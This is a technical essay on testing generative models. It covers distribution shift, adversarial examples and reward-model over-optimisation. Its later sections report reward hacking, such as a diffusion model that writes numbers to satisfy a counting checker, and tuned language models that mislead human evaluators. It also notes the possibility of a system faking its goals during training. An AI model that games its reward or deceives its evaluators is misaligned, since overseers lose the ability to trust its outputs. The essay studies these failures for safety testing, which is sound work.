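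A model can have the right collision probability and still give individual answers too often or too rarely. For example, a model that swapped the probabilities of the most and least common answers would score perfectly. Rare answers also hardly affect the score, since an answer that 2% of people give contributes only 0.0004 to C. A model could stop giving several rare answers and still have a ratio close to 1, so a developer who fine-tunes a model to restore its variety should count them separately.

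## Testing under distribution shift

A model that produces every kind of output at the right rate matches one reference distribution. Its users may need a different mixture of outputs, or may give it inputs unlike anything in its training data. A tester has to treat these cases separately, because "typical" means something different in each.

| Shift | Example for a model trained on product photographs of clocks | What is typical afterwards |
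|---|---|---|
| New proportions | A teacher needs every time of day equally often | 10:10 is typical in training but rare in use |
| Edge of the training data | A user asks for a square alarm clock with a green dial and Roman numerals | Each feature is fairly common alone, but the combination is rare |
| Unfamiliar inputs | A user supplies thermal images of clocks | All are atypical of the training data, though some are good examples of thermal images |

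A report on a test under distribution shift should specify whether "typical" means typical in training or typical in use. Real shifts often combine more than one kind of change. For example, a new hospital may see different patients and also stain its tissue slides differently.

### The same cases in new proportions

Suppose a model has to choose between two answers. The common answer is right in 95% of cases and the rare one in 5%. A cue in the input points to the right answer 90% of the time, whichever answer that is.

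In 1,000 cases, the cue indicates the rare answer 140 times. It is right in 45 of them (90% of the 50 rare cases) and wrong in 95 (10% of the 950 common ones), so the common answer is more likely to be correct even then. Always giving the common answer is therefore the most accurate rule, with 95% accuracy, compared with 90% for following the cue.

If the two answers become equally common, the rule that ignores the cue scores 50%. Following the cue still scores 90%.

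Generative models often do something in between, giving each answer with the probability it had in training. When the cue points to the rare answer, such a model gives it 45 times in 140 (32%).

| Rule | Accuracy on common cases | Accuracy on rare cases | Overall at 95:5 | Overall at 50:50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always give the common answer | 100% | 0% | 95% | 50% |
| Follow the cue | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
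| Draw at training probabilities | 96% | 29% | 93% | 63% |

If only the proportions of common and rare cases change, the model's accuracy on each kind stays the same, and a tester who knows those accuracies can calculate the overall score for any mixture without running a new test. Accuracy on rare cases is hard to measure precisely because a random test set contains few of them. If 5% of cases are rare, a test set of 1,000 contains about 50, and if the model gets half of those right, the standard error of its accuracy on them is about 7 percentage points.

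A developer can correct for new proportions without retraining if the model reports well-calibrated probabilities. When the cue points to the rare answer, the odds in favor of that answer are 45 to 95 in training. Making the two answers equally common multiplies these odds by 19, to 855 to 95, which is a probability of 90%. This calculation follows the Bayesian account of the cipher errors, but removes the common answer's advantage.

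### Generative and discriminative classifiers

The cue in that example stayed reliable, but a shift can also make a cue misleading. CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, contains very few blond men. A classifier trained on it to recognise blond hair can do well by partly relying on gender, and will then fail on blond men.

Most classifiers are discriminative, meaning they learn the probability of a label given the input. A generative classifier learns how probable the input is under each label, then uses Bayes' rule to find the most probable label.

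To classify a photograph with a diffusion model, a program adds noise to it many times and has the model predict the noise under each possible label. It then picks the label with the smallest average error. With a language model, the program puts each label in front of the text in turn and picks the label that makes the text most probable.

In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) compared this approach with four discriminative training methods on five benchmarks. They trained every model from scratch and chose the settings without using the shifted data. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the best discriminative result in each column.

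| Benchmark | Ordinary data: discriminative | Ordinary data: generative | Shifted data: discriminative | Shifted data: generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (type of bird) | 90.8 | 96.8 | 32.9 | 79.4 |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 94.1 | 91.2 | 68.9 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon (tissue slides) | 95.2 | 98.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 52.1 | 62.8 | 31.8 | 35.8 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 90.6 | 79.8 | 58.1 | 61.4 |

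The shifted data for Camelyon came from a hospital absent from training. For the other datasets, the score is the classifier's accuracy on the group where it did worst. In FMoW, that group's data also came from a later period than the training data.

The generative classifiers did better on all five shifts, by margins ranging from half a point to more than 46 points. On CivilComments, they scored 3 points higher than the discriminative classifier on the worst group but 11 points lower on ordinary comments. They would suit someone who needs a minimum standard for every group, but the discriminative classifier would classify more comments correctly.

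Li and colleagues think a discriminative classifier stops learning too early. Once a shortcut gives confident, correct answers on most training examples, those examples barely change the network any more, and the network memorises the exceptions. A generative classifier has to model the whole input, so the shortcut alone is never enough. In their measurements on CivilComments, the learning signal from majority examples quickly vanished in the discriminative model but not in the generative one, which fits this account.

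They also compared the two kinds of classifier on CivilComments, using the same architecture and number of parameters for both. Accuracy on the worst group was 35.7% for the discriminative classifier and 61.4% for the generative one, so model size doesn't explain the difference there. Model size is harder to rule out for the images, where the generative network had 395 million parameters and the smallest discriminative one had 26 million. Larger discriminative networks did no better on Waterbirds, but even the largest was several times smaller than the generative network.

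This advantage can disappear when the most reliable feature becomes noisier, as Li and colleagues showed in an artificial example. They gave two simple linear classifiers one feature that almost perfectly identified the label, a shortcut that was right 90% of the time, and 1,024 features of pure noise. The generative classifier put almost no weight on the shortcut after 16 examples, while the discriminative one needed thousands. When the researchers made the good feature four times noisier, the generative classifier did worse on both ordinary and shifted data, even though that feature alone would still have been right about 95% of the time, more often than the shortcut.

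Peng and Jin (2025), in *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They trained models on images with random wrong labels. With half the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, a discriminative classifier's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%, but the share of a diffusion model's images that matched the requested label fell from 94% to 41%. However, a generator that imitated those training data perfectly would match the request only about half the time, so imitation accounts for most of the fall. With 100 classes, the share fell from 65% to 17%. Imitation alone would have reduced it to about 33%, so the wrong labels did further damage. Peng and Jin corrupted the training data but did not change the test inputs, so their result is little evidence of how a generative classifier copes with a shift.

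*Emotion Diffusion Classifier with Adaptive Margin Discrepancy Training for Facial Expression Recognition* (2026) claims that a new training method makes a diffusion classifier faster, more accurate and more robust under distribution shift. Speed matters because a diffusion classifier has to run its network many times for every possible label. Li and colleagues say this currently takes too much computation to be practical.

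### Requests at the edge of the training data

An image generator may have seen every feature in a request in training but hardly any examples that combine them. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Non-parametric Statistics to Images*, tested this situation with a model that draws galaxies, trained on 216,000 telescope images. The user specifies five numbers, which describe how concentrated, asymmetric and clumpy the galaxy's light is, how unevenly the light is spread across the pixels, and how far the brightest regions lie from the centre. The researchers measured these properties in the model's outputs with the same software they had used on the real galaxies, so the test didn't depend on anyone's judgement of the pictures.

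They first prescribed one property and filled in the other four with values that usually go with it. Depending on the property, between 88% and almost 100% of the valid images matched the prescribed value to within 10% of the property's range. But a program that always returned the median would pass 69% to 89% of the time, because most galaxies have middling values. For clumpiness, the model scored 99.8% and the median 87.5%, so the model's near-perfect score is weaker evidence of control than it seems.

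The model also tended to overshoot low requested values and undershoot high ones. Measurement noise might cause some of this. The galaxies with the highest measured asymmetry include some whose asymmetry was measured too high by chance, so a model that learns what such galaxies usually look like will generate less asymmetric ones. Xu and colleagues mention an effect of this kind but did not test for it.

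For requests that specified all five properties, the researchers took the values from a real galaxy and changed one by up to 10% of its range. Every value stayed within its normal limits, but some combinations became very rare. They estimated how well the training data supported each combination by fitting a smooth density to the five properties. As support fell, errors grew, and several properties drifted towards better-represented combinations. In the sparsest region, corresponding to the lowest 0.135% of training scores, 22.5% of valid images still matched all five requested values within 10%.

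Xu and colleagues don't report how often images matched all five properties for well-supported requests, but their single-property results allow a rough comparison. If those rates also held for complete requests, between 62% and 88% of images would match on all five, depending on how often the same image failed on more than one property. A rate of 22.5% would then be a large drop, though far from a complete failure.

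The 22.5% may also overstate the model's performance. The change to each request was no larger than the tolerance for a match, so a model could pass by producing a galaxy with the original combination. A stricter test would change a value by two or three times the tolerance, then check whether the output is closer to the request or to the original. The tester should also check that real galaxies with the requested combination exist, because a combination with low density in the training data could be either rare or impossible.

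### Inputs unlike any in training

A network has to return something even when an input resembles nothing it has seen. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that the output often moves towards a constant, namely the answer that would give the lowest average training loss if the network could not see the input at all:

f* = the f that minimises (1/N) Σ L(f, yᵢ),

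where L is the loss, y₁ to y_N are the training labels and f is a single answer for every input. With squared error, f* is the average label. For a standard classifier, it is the frequency of each label in training.

This constant isn't necessarily a typical answer. If one label makes up 95% of the training data, a network that falls back on the frequencies will choose that label, as will the rule that ignores the cue. If ten labels are equally common, the network will give each a probability of 10% and favour none. An average label, like an average image, may not resemble any real example.

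Kang and colleagues tested the idea on eight datasets of images and text, with three kinds of loss. They measured how unfamiliar each test set was by training a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training data, and then measured how far the main network's outputs were from the constant. The more easily the classifier could tell the two sets apart, the closer the outputs generally came to the constant.

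Each layer of a network multiplies its input by learned weights and adds a learned constant. Their explanation is that features of familiar inputs line up with the weights and stay large, while features of unfamiliar inputs line up less well and shrink from layer to layer. The added constants then determine most of the output, and in the trained networks these constants came close to f*. Networks that predicted both a value and its uncertainty gave a larger uncertainty for unfamiliar inputs, which makes it unlikely that the outputs were simply shrinking towards zero.

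The pattern has exceptions. When the researchers added speckled noise to photographs of faces, an age-estimation network's predictions moved away from the average, toward higher ages, perhaps because it treated rough texture as wrinkles. A digit classifier's outputs also moved away from the constant when the researchers altered the digits to mislead it.

The shifted set of Amazon reviews included only reviews the model had misclassified, which may have exaggerated the effect there. The measure of unfamiliarity can also be misleading, because a test set made up entirely of one familiar kind of image is easy to tell apart from the full training set, even though the network may handle it well.

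The networks in that study are small and old by current standards, and later work shows that the fallback depends on the model and its training. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained small networks to compute x² from values between −3 and 3. One network used GELU, an activation function common in current language models. At x = 200 it returned about 1,100 instead of 40,000, and its output kept growing in a straight line as x increased. A network with an activation function that levels off returned about 20 on one side of the training range and 23 on the other, although the largest target output in training was 9.

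Rocha and colleagues conclude that networks with few inputs and unbounded outputs tend to extrapolate linearly, while bounded outputs, normalisation layers and high-dimensional inputs favour a constant output. Kang and colleagues saw similar behaviour without normalisation, so it can't be essential. Rocha and colleagues add that a constant output can be the more dangerous failure, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible, middling answer than an absurdly large one.

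A language model's fallback answer to unfamiliar questions depends on later training. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, now an old model, on multiple-choice questions. The correct letters were evenly spread among the questions the model already knew something about, but for unfamiliar questions the researchers made half the target answers B and half C. On new questions, the model's answers approached an even split between B and C as the questions became less familiar. The default it had learned for questions it couldn't answer therefore differed from the overall mix of answers in its fine-tuning data.

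Developers can use this to choose a safer default. When the researchers labelled the unfamiliar questions in a trivia set "I don't know", the model gave that reply more often as new questions became less familiar. This trend disappeared when they put the same number of "I don't know" labels on randomly chosen questions.

Good results within the training range don't show which of these behaviours a model will have outside it. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) gives the example of a sine wave between −π and π and a polynomial that approximates it. With a ninth-degree polynomial, the two never differ by more than about 0.007 in that range, but at 2π the wave is 0 and the polynomial is 11.9. A model could learn either rule and pass a test within the range, so the tester needs data from outside it.

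### A test by level of training support

To find out what a shift does to typical and atypical cases, the tester can do the following:

1. Sort the cases into groups by how well the training data support them, using counts or distances that don't come from the model under test.
2. Collect about the same number of cases for each group, both from the original source and from the new one.
3. Measure accuracy for each group before and after the shift.
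4. Record how often the wrong answers are the typical answer, and what a program that always gave the typical answer would score.

Step 1 raises the same problems as out-of-distribution detection. Some generators may eventually help with this step. *Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation* (2026) describes a model that returns a score with each output, meant to be much higher for requests outside the training data. The tester would still have to check that score on requests already known to fall inside or outside that data.

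The following numbers are invented.

| Support in training | Share of cases before | Share after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many similar examples | 90% | 60% | 95% | 93% |
| Few similar examples | 9% | 30% | 80% | 70% |
| No close example | 1% | 10% | 50% | 30% |

Overall accuracy falls from 93.2% to 79.8%. If the groups' shares had changed but accuracy within each group had not, it would have fallen to 86.0%. About 7 points of the loss therefore come from the new shares and about 6 from worse performance within the groups. Reweighting the old results by the new shares would have predicted only the 7-point loss.

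In this table, the well-supported cases lose only 2 points. The model may still distinguish them from atypical cases, or it may give the typical answer to almost everything. To find out which, the tester needs to measure how often the model gives the typical answer when that answer is right, and how often it does so when an atypical answer is right. The rule that always gives the typical answer produces rates of 100% and 100%, while following the cue produces 90% and 10%. If a shift leaves the first rate at 90% but raises the second from 10% to 60%, the model still produces the typical outputs mainly because it gives them by default.

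Alzahrani and colleagues' counting test allows a rough version of this comparison. Their models gave the usual count for 92% of ordinary pictures and wrongly gave it for about 39% of altered ones. The models were clearly using the pictures, but they also often defaulted to the usual count.

None of the studies of shift above reports the rates for both typical and atypical outputs before and after a change, but their indirect evidence suggests that models fall back on a default. The galaxy model drifted towards common combinations as support fell, and language models returned whatever answer their training had attached to unfamiliar questions. The default is most likely to be a typical output when one answer dominates the training data and the input gives the model little usable information. When answers are evenly spread, the default may be an even guess among them, and a network with unlimited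 outputs may have no stable default.

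## Testing under adversarial pressure and optimisation

People sometimes choose inputs or outputs for their effect on a model, whereas nobody chooses a new hospital's slides to make a model fail. An attacker can look for a tiny change to a photograph that makes a classifier mislabel it, so the input stays close to a real example. A developer can search a generator's outputs for the one with the highest learned score, and this search can end far from anything in the training data. A model can withstand one kind of search and fail under the other, so each needs its own test.

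### Distance to the nearest mistake

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to cause an error. For a classifier f and an image x, the adversarial distance is

d(x) = the smallest ‖δ‖ for which f(x + δ) ≠ f(x),

where δ is the list of changes to the pixel values and ‖δ‖ is its length. If the classifier is linear and picks a label by the sign of w·x + b, this distance is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖. For a deep network, an exact answer usually takes too much computation. An attack program instead changes the image step by step in the direction that most favours another label, then looks for a smaller change that still works. Whatever it finds is an upper limit on the true distance.

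Tiny changes to an image can alter a classifier's output because there are so many pixels. A linear classifier for CIFAR-10 images has 3,072 inputs. If its weights are equal in size but mixed in sign, and every input moves slightly in the direction that lowers the score, all 3,072 effects add up. If the inputs move by the same amount in random directions, most of the effects cancel. The chosen change therefore moves the score √3,072, or about 55, times as far as a random one typically does.

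Pierre Stock and Moustapha Cissé suggested in 2017 that images which resist adversarial attacks are prototypes of their class. Carlini and colleagues later compared five scores, one of which used the same idea by measuring an image's distance from the boundary between classes. A network trained on many similar images tends to put this boundary far from them, whereas an unusual image may have only a small region around it that the network labels correctly.

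A measured distance may be large only because the attack was weak. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine newly published defences and found that seven worked mainly by making the gradients useless to an attacker. Their stronger attacks defeated six of those seven completely and one in part. A tester who ranks images by adversarial distance should therefore run several attacks and keep the smallest distance for each image.

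Comparisons of typical and atypical images should also allow for differences in accuracy before the attack. Suppose an attack reduces a classifier's accuracy from 95% to 60% on typical images and from 60% to 15% on atypical ones. The classifier keeps 63% of its correct answers on typical images but only 25% on atypical ones, even though the falls of 35 and 45 percentage points look similar.

### Adversarial training on atypical examples

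The standard defence is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks each training image and trains the network on the result. The network's weights θ are chosen to minimise the average over the training set of

max L(f_θ(x + δ), y), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where L is the loss, y is the correct label and ε limits the size of the change. The network has to give the right label to a small region around each image as well as to the image itself.

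Feldman's theory suggests that memorising an atypical training image helps a model classify similar test images. In 2021, Han Xu and colleagues tested whether this benefit carries over to attacked images. They identified atypical examples using memorisation scores like Feldman and Zhang's, and found that adversarially trained networks could fit those examples, including the attacked versions. Fitting them improved accuracy on unaltered atypical test images but hardly improved it on attacked ones.

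A likely reason is that a test image seldom matches the memorised one exactly. With only one training example, the region that the model labels correctly may be just large enough to include the test image, so an attack can easily push the image out. Common kinds of image have many training examples whose regions overlap, which makes it harder for an attack to push a test image outside them.

Xu and colleagues also found that memorising some atypical images made the network worse on typical ones. Suppose a training image labelled "cat" looks much like a dog. In ordinary training, the network has to fit only that image, but in adversarial training it must also label everything close to it "cat", including images that resemble ordinary dogs. The researchers got a better balance of accuracy and robustness by giving less weight to the harmful examples while still fitting the useful ones.

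Accuracy is much lower for some classes than for others. In a separate study that year, Xu and colleagues reported that one adversarially trained network correctly labelled 93% of unaltered car images and 67% of attacked ones, compared with 65% and 17% for cats. CIFAR-10 has equal numbers of car and cat images, so frequency can't explain the gap. Cats look more like other classes, such as dogs, and may vary more.

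Later studies connect these results to overfitting and class imbalance. Chen Liu and colleagues traced part of the overfitting in adversarial training to attempts to fit hard examples. In 2024, Xinli Yue and colleagues studied training sets in which some classes were much rarer than others. They found that ordinary data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, improved robustness, and they attributed this to the greater variety of the data. That fits the explanation above, because more varied examples of a rare kind would protect a larger region.

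Overall robustness has improved since Xu and colleagues' work, but it remains well below ordinary accuracy. In 2024, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images, when the best accuracy on unaltered ones was close to 100%. They projected that accuracy on attacked images would level off at about 90%. They estimated that people would also reach only about 90%, because some attacks had changed the image so much that its original label no longer fitted. Those images are errors in the test set, and testers should remove them before attributing mistakes to the network. An atypical image may need a smaller change to become invalid, so testers should check both typical and atypical images.

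All these networks are image classifiers from before 2025. The results show that adversarial training can protect atypical inputs less well than typical ones, but they don't measure the gap in a current generative model.

### Why the highest-scoring image looks strange

In 2015, Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune searched for images that classifiers would score very highly. Some looked like static or abstract patterns, yet the networks assigned them to familiar classes with more than 99% confidence. Around that time, other researchers altered photographs to increase the activity of chosen parts of a network, which filled the pictures with eyes and animal faces.

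Part of the problem arises even with a perfect classifier. Take the earlier distribution with one group of outputs around −3 and another around +3, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. A classifier that knows this distribution exactly gives the right-hand group odds of

p(right | x) / p(left | x) = exp(24x).

These odds keep rising as x increases. They are far higher at x = 30 than at x = 3, although 30 is 54 standard deviations from the centre of the right-hand group. The classifier is correct, since a value of 30 is far more likely to come from the right-hand group than the left, but the odds don't measure how likely either group is to produce such a value. Sampling from the right-hand group gives a value between 2 and 4 about 95% of the time.

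Bayes' rule separates the two tasks:

log p(x | y) = log p(y | x) + log p(x) − log p(y).

A classifier gives only log p(y | x), the log probability of label y given image x. A generator also has to learn log p(x), which is very low for static. Maximising the classifier's score therefore ignores how improbable the image is. A real classifier also makes mistakes on static, because its training data barely constrain its output there.

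Maximising the whole right-hand side would not restore normal pictures either. It would find the image with the highest probability density for the label, which is likely to be a cartoon or a blur, like those Karczewski and colleagues found. A sampler returns ordinary pictures because it draws from the distribution instead of maximising density.

How strange the results look depends on the classifier and the search method. Shibani Santurkar and colleagues showed in 2019 that maximising the class scores of an adversarially trained classifier could produce images of recognisable objects. In 2025, Stanislav Fort and Jonathan Whitaker got realistic pictures from CLIP, a network that matches images with captions, by optimising each picture at many resolutions at once. So networks trained only to recognise images can learn much of what is needed to generate them. Both methods also restricted the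 search, which kept it away from the noisy patterns that plain maximisation produces, so neither result shows that the highest-scoring image overall would look normal.

### What happens as the KL penalty falls

Preference tuning similarly searches for outputs that a reward model scores highly. With a KL penalty of strength β, the optimal solution multiplies each output's original probability by exp(r/β), where r is its learned reward, and then rescales the results to sum to 1.

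Suppose a base model writes ordinary answers 90% of the time and excellent ones 10% of the time. About one answer in a million is an exploit, a worthless answer that the reward model scores too highly. The reward model gives ordinary answers 1, excellent answers 2 and exploits 5, while their true values are 1, 2 and 0. These invented numbers give the following results.

| Penalty β | Ordinary | Excellent | Exploits | Average learned reward | Average true value |
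|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 90% | 10% | 0.0001% | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 77% | 23% | 0.005% | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| 1/2 | 55% | 45% | 0.2% | 1.46 | 1.45 |
| 1/3 | 29% | 65% | 5% | 1.87 | 1.60 |
| 1/4 | 6% | 36% | 58% | 3.69 | 0.78 |
| 1/5 | 0.2% | 3% | 97% | 4.90 | 0.06 |

Relaxing the penalty helps at first because it makes excellent answers more common. But as the penalty falls from 1/3 to 1/4, exploits come to dominate the answers. The learned reward doubles while the true value halves, so a developer who watched only the learned reward would think the tuning was going very well.

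A test on samples from the base model would almost certainly miss the problem. A set of 10,000 samples has about a 1% chance of including an exploit, and the reward model is perfectly accurate on all other outputs. The reward model's average error under the base model is 0.000005.

### Measured over-optimisation

Real reward models behave much like the one in the table. In 2020, Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI tuned a language model to summarise online posts and gradually let it move further from its starting point. People liked the summaries more at first, then less, while the reward model's predictions kept rising. Some of the most heavily optimised summaries were misspelt rants that ended with a demand for a policy change.

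Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the pattern more precisely in 2022. Collecting human judgements at every step would have cost too much, so they treated a large reward model as the true standard and trained smaller reward models on its labels. They then optimised against the smaller models and scored the results with the large one.

One of their methods was best-of-n sampling, in which the program draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. Its divergence from the original model, in natural logarithms, is

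KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

With d as the square root of this divergence, the gain in true reward closely followed

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β are fitted constants, and this β has nothing to do with the strength of the penalty. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the best n would be about 1,400, with a gain of 1.25. Raising n to 60,000, the largest value they tried, would reduce the gain to about 1.16.

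For reinforcement learning, the fitted formula was R(d) = d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls. The peak was higher with reward models that were larger or trained on more data. Adding a KL penalty raised the learned reward at a given distance but did not measurably improve the true reward. In that setup, the penalty worked much like stopping training early. The true reward came from a large reward model standing in for people, so a gain on it might include errors that both models share.

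Image models also exploit learned scores. In 2023, Kevin Black and colleagues tuned a diffusion model to draw a requested number of animals and used a vision-language model to check the count. The generator learned to write something resembling the requested number in the picture instead of drawing that many animals, and the checker accepted it. Chen and colleagues tried to correct a milder case, a reward model's preference for glossy images.

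Newer tuning methods have not removed the effect. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues found in 2024 that models tuned directly on preference data, without a separate reward model, also got worse as they moved away from the starting model. Some declined before completing one pass through the data. In 2025, Hadi Khalaf and colleagues studied best-of-n and related ways of selecting outputs, and showed mathematically that for a broad class of them, true quality typically rises and then declines. They proposed stopping the selection near the estimated peak, which requires an independent measure of true quality.

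A reward model's accuracy on ordinary comparisons doesn't reliably predict where quality will peak when a model is optimised against it. Xueru Wen and colleagues found in 2024 that reward models with similar accuracy could lead to tuned models of quite different quality. Two reward models can agree on nearly every ordinary answer but differ on the rare ones that optimisation will find.

The likely damage also depends on how large the rare errors can be. In 2024, Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso proved that a KL penalty may give no protection if the errors have heavy tails. Suppose the chance that an output's learned reward exceeds M is 1/M², and those outputs are no better than any others. A tuned model can devote a share of 1/√M of its outputs to them. This adds at least about √M to the average learned reward, at a cost in divergence of roughly

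(1/√M) log(M^(3/2)).

When M is one million, one output in a thousand has an extremely high reward. This raises the average reward by about 1,000, but the divergence is only about 0.02. As M grows, the average reward rises without limit and the divergence shrinks towards zero, so the penalty has almost no effect. Kwa and colleagues examined several open reward models and found tails consistent with light-tailed errors, for which they proved a much more favourable result. Other kinds of reward could still have heavy tails.

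Combining several reward models can reduce over-optimisation. In 2023, Thomas Coste and colleagues trained groups of reward models and used cautious scores, such as the lowest in the group. This nearly eliminated over-optimisation in best-of-n sampling, and also in reinforcement learning when they added a small KL penalty. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that some exploits still worked because every reward model in the group made the same mistake.

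A tester can check for over-optimisation without retraining the generator:

1. Draw several thousand outputs for each of a set of prompts.
2. Select the output with the highest learned score from random groups of 1, 4, 16, 64, 256 and so on.
3. Have people, or an independent program that checks the facts, judge the selected outputs without seeing the scores.
4. Plot both scores against the size of the group, separately for typical and atypical requests.

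If the two lines separate earlier for atypical requests, the learned score is less reliable there. The tester should also count how many of the selected outputs are atypical, since selecting by a score that is higher for familiar text can remove them well before it starts to favour nonsense. Stable results up to 256 don't show that training would be safe, because training can search much more extensively.

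### Faces, noses and human values

People who disagree about the risks of advanced AI draw opposite conclusions from these results. In a 2009 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that human values are fragile, meaning that leaving out one part could ruin the outcome. For example, a powerful system that had learned everything people value except their dislike of boredom might fill the future with repetitions of one perfect moment.

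Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, compares the claim that human values are fragile to saying that human faces are fragile because a face without a nose doesn't look like a face. A child who draws a face from memory may forget the nose, but a network that learns from photographs makes different kinds of errors. Almost none of the faces on a website of generated portraits were obviously misshapen, though she once saw one made of neon green goo. Leaving out boredom is the kind of mistake a person makes when listing human values, so a system that learns them from many examples may come much closer.

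Grace adds that learned values may only need to be close to human ones. People already differ in their values, and most would not regard a future shaped by someone else's values as worthless. She therefore asks whether the learned values are close enough, and she expects more data to bring them closer. She makes an important exception for a system that has quite different goals, understands that it is in training, and pretends to have the intended ones.

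Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that he would take notice when the image a model scores as most face-like looks human. The generated portraits are samples, whereas a powerful system that acted on learned values would search for the future that ranks highest by those values, which is closer to maximising a classifier's score.

Defenders of the analogy answered that current image generators don't work by maximising. A diffusion model draws from the distribution of images that fit the request, and making it larger or training it longer gives more realistic pictures, not more extreme ones. A planning system could work the same way, by sampling from realistic plans that lead to good results. Someone can still turn up the guidance until the pictures become bizarre, but developers have good reason to avoid that setting.

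(The website used a GAN, not a diffusion model. This makes little difference, since a trained GAN also produces samples. During training, though, its generator does try to raise the discriminator's score, and the developer keeps updating the discriminator partly so that the generator can't settle on one of its defects.)

One defender suggested that the face at the centre of a generator's input space is the most face-like and looks perfectly normal. This is roughly true of the GAN in question. Tero Karras and colleagues, who built it, found that moving towards the centre gives an average-looking face without visible faults. But that face is neither the densest image in pixel space nor the one a face classifier would score highest, so the suggestion doesn't answer Soares.

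### What a search requires of a learned score

Much of the disagreement comes down to the difference between a score that is accurate on average and one that is accurate everywhere. Let u(x) be the true value of an option and û(x) the learned one. Suppose they never differ by more than e, and the search picks x̂, the option with the highest learned value, when the best option is really x*. Then

u(x̂) ≥ û(x̂) − e ≥ û(x*) − e ≥ u(x*) − 2e.

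The search loses at most 2e, however extensive it is. If Grace's small distance were a limit like this on every option within reach, her conclusion would follow, and values would not be fragile in the feared sense.

The portraits can't establish such a limit, because they test the model only on the kinds of outputs it usually produces. The exploits in the table ruined the result even though their average error was 0.000005. Maximising a score favours errors that raise it, so the search tends to find places where the learned value is too high.

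A developer can limit the damage by keeping the search close to the original distribution. In 2015, Jessica Taylor proposed the quantiliser, a system that picks at random from, say, the top 1% of options as ranked by the learned score. No option can become more than 100 times as likely as it was originally, so an average error of 0.000005 can grow to at most 0.0005.

Critics of the analogy object that this gives up quality for typicality. Someone who wants an excellent essay doesn't want the most typical one, and may not want a random choice from the better ones either. With the quantiliser, an excellent kind of plan that originally appears once in a million draws can appear at most once in 10,000 afterwards, the same limit that applies to an equally rare exploit. The loss hardly matters for faces, because good faces are common in the training data. It matters more for plans if the best ones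 are unlike anything people have tried.

The defenders answer that developers can keep training. A planning model can learn from its own simulated plans, which would make useful new plans less rare, and developers can retrain the scorer whenever the planner changes. Some practical support comes from Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, who in 2022 updated their reward models and language models about once a week with fresh human judgements and reported that this steadily improved them.

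Retraining works only if people can recognise the new mistakes. Almost anyone can tell whether a portrait has a nose, but a plan or a long argument can look good and still be wrong. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tuned language models on human feedback, then gave people a few minutes to check the models' answers. The tuned models became more convincing without getting better at the tasks. People accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming problems. Retraining a scorer on those people's judgements would have reproduced their mistakes.

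There is also no single distance between two sets of values. A small change in a network's internal numbers could be a large change to a person, and its effect depends on how the system acts on its values. A system that samples cautiously and accepts corrections can do well with a score that would be disastrous in a system that maximises it. (High stakes raise another question, about how much harm a very rare failure could do, even if the system only samples.)

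### Drawing a face without having seen one

One critic proposed training a diffusion model on a general collection of images with every face removed, then using a classifier to guide it towards faces. This would test whether staying near the training distribution prevents a model from producing something really new. The critic predicted that good faces would be very hard or impossible to get, and that most attempts would look nightmarish.

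The formula for classifier guidance, with strength s, gives some reason to agree. Suppose the faceless model gives realistic faces a total probability of one in a trillion and face-like junk one in a billion, and the classifier scores both at 0.99. The junk will outnumber the faces by 1,000 to 1 at every value of s. Stronger guidance can suppress landscapes and cars, but it can't separate two things the classifier scores equally. A better classifier could tell them apart, so the result would depend on the classifier as well as the generator.

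For a fair test, a researcher would train two matching models, one with faces in the training data and one without, and guide both with the same classifier at several strengths. People who didn't know which model made each image would then judge whether it showed a valid face. Removing the faces would take a lot of work, since statues, drawings, reflections and small background figures can all include them. Repeating the experiment with another category, such as clocks, would show whether the result is specific to faces.

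In a related experiment with a more hopeful result, Hui Ren and colleagues (2024) trained a text-to-image model on data from which they had removed graphic art, then added a small component trained on a few examples of an artist's style. People judged the results comparable to those of models trained on large amounts of art. But the model did receive those few examples, and a style may be easier to add than an object with its own structure, so the outcome of the proposed test is still uncertain.

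Even a clear result would be weak evidence about human values, because Grace assumes that the training data contain plenty of examples of them. It would be more relevant to the claim that staying close to past plans rules out good new plans.

The evidence supports Grace's narrower point that networks can learn a complicated category from examples without leaving out its main features, so a fear based on the omissions in hand-written lists doesn't transfer directly to them. It also supports Soares on maximisation, since searches against ordinary classifiers and reward models have repeatedly found bad outputs with high scores. The defenders are right that sampling from a diffusion model is not such a search, though tuning or strong guidance can add one. Nobody has shown that a learned score for human values would stay accurate under a search much stronger than today's, or that future systems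 will need to search that hard, and a million normal faces from a generator are almost no evidence on either question.

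## What typical behaviour says about average and worst cases

A million normal faces show how a generator usually behaves, but they are weaker evidence of how much harm it does on average, and even weaker evidence of the worst it can do.

Let L(x) be the loss that output x causes, and P(x) the probability that the model produces x in use. Typical-case performance is the loss on an ordinary output, and the median loss is a simple measure of it. Average-case performance is the expected loss, Σ P(x) L(x). Worst-case performance is the largest loss from any output that counts as possible, however improbable.

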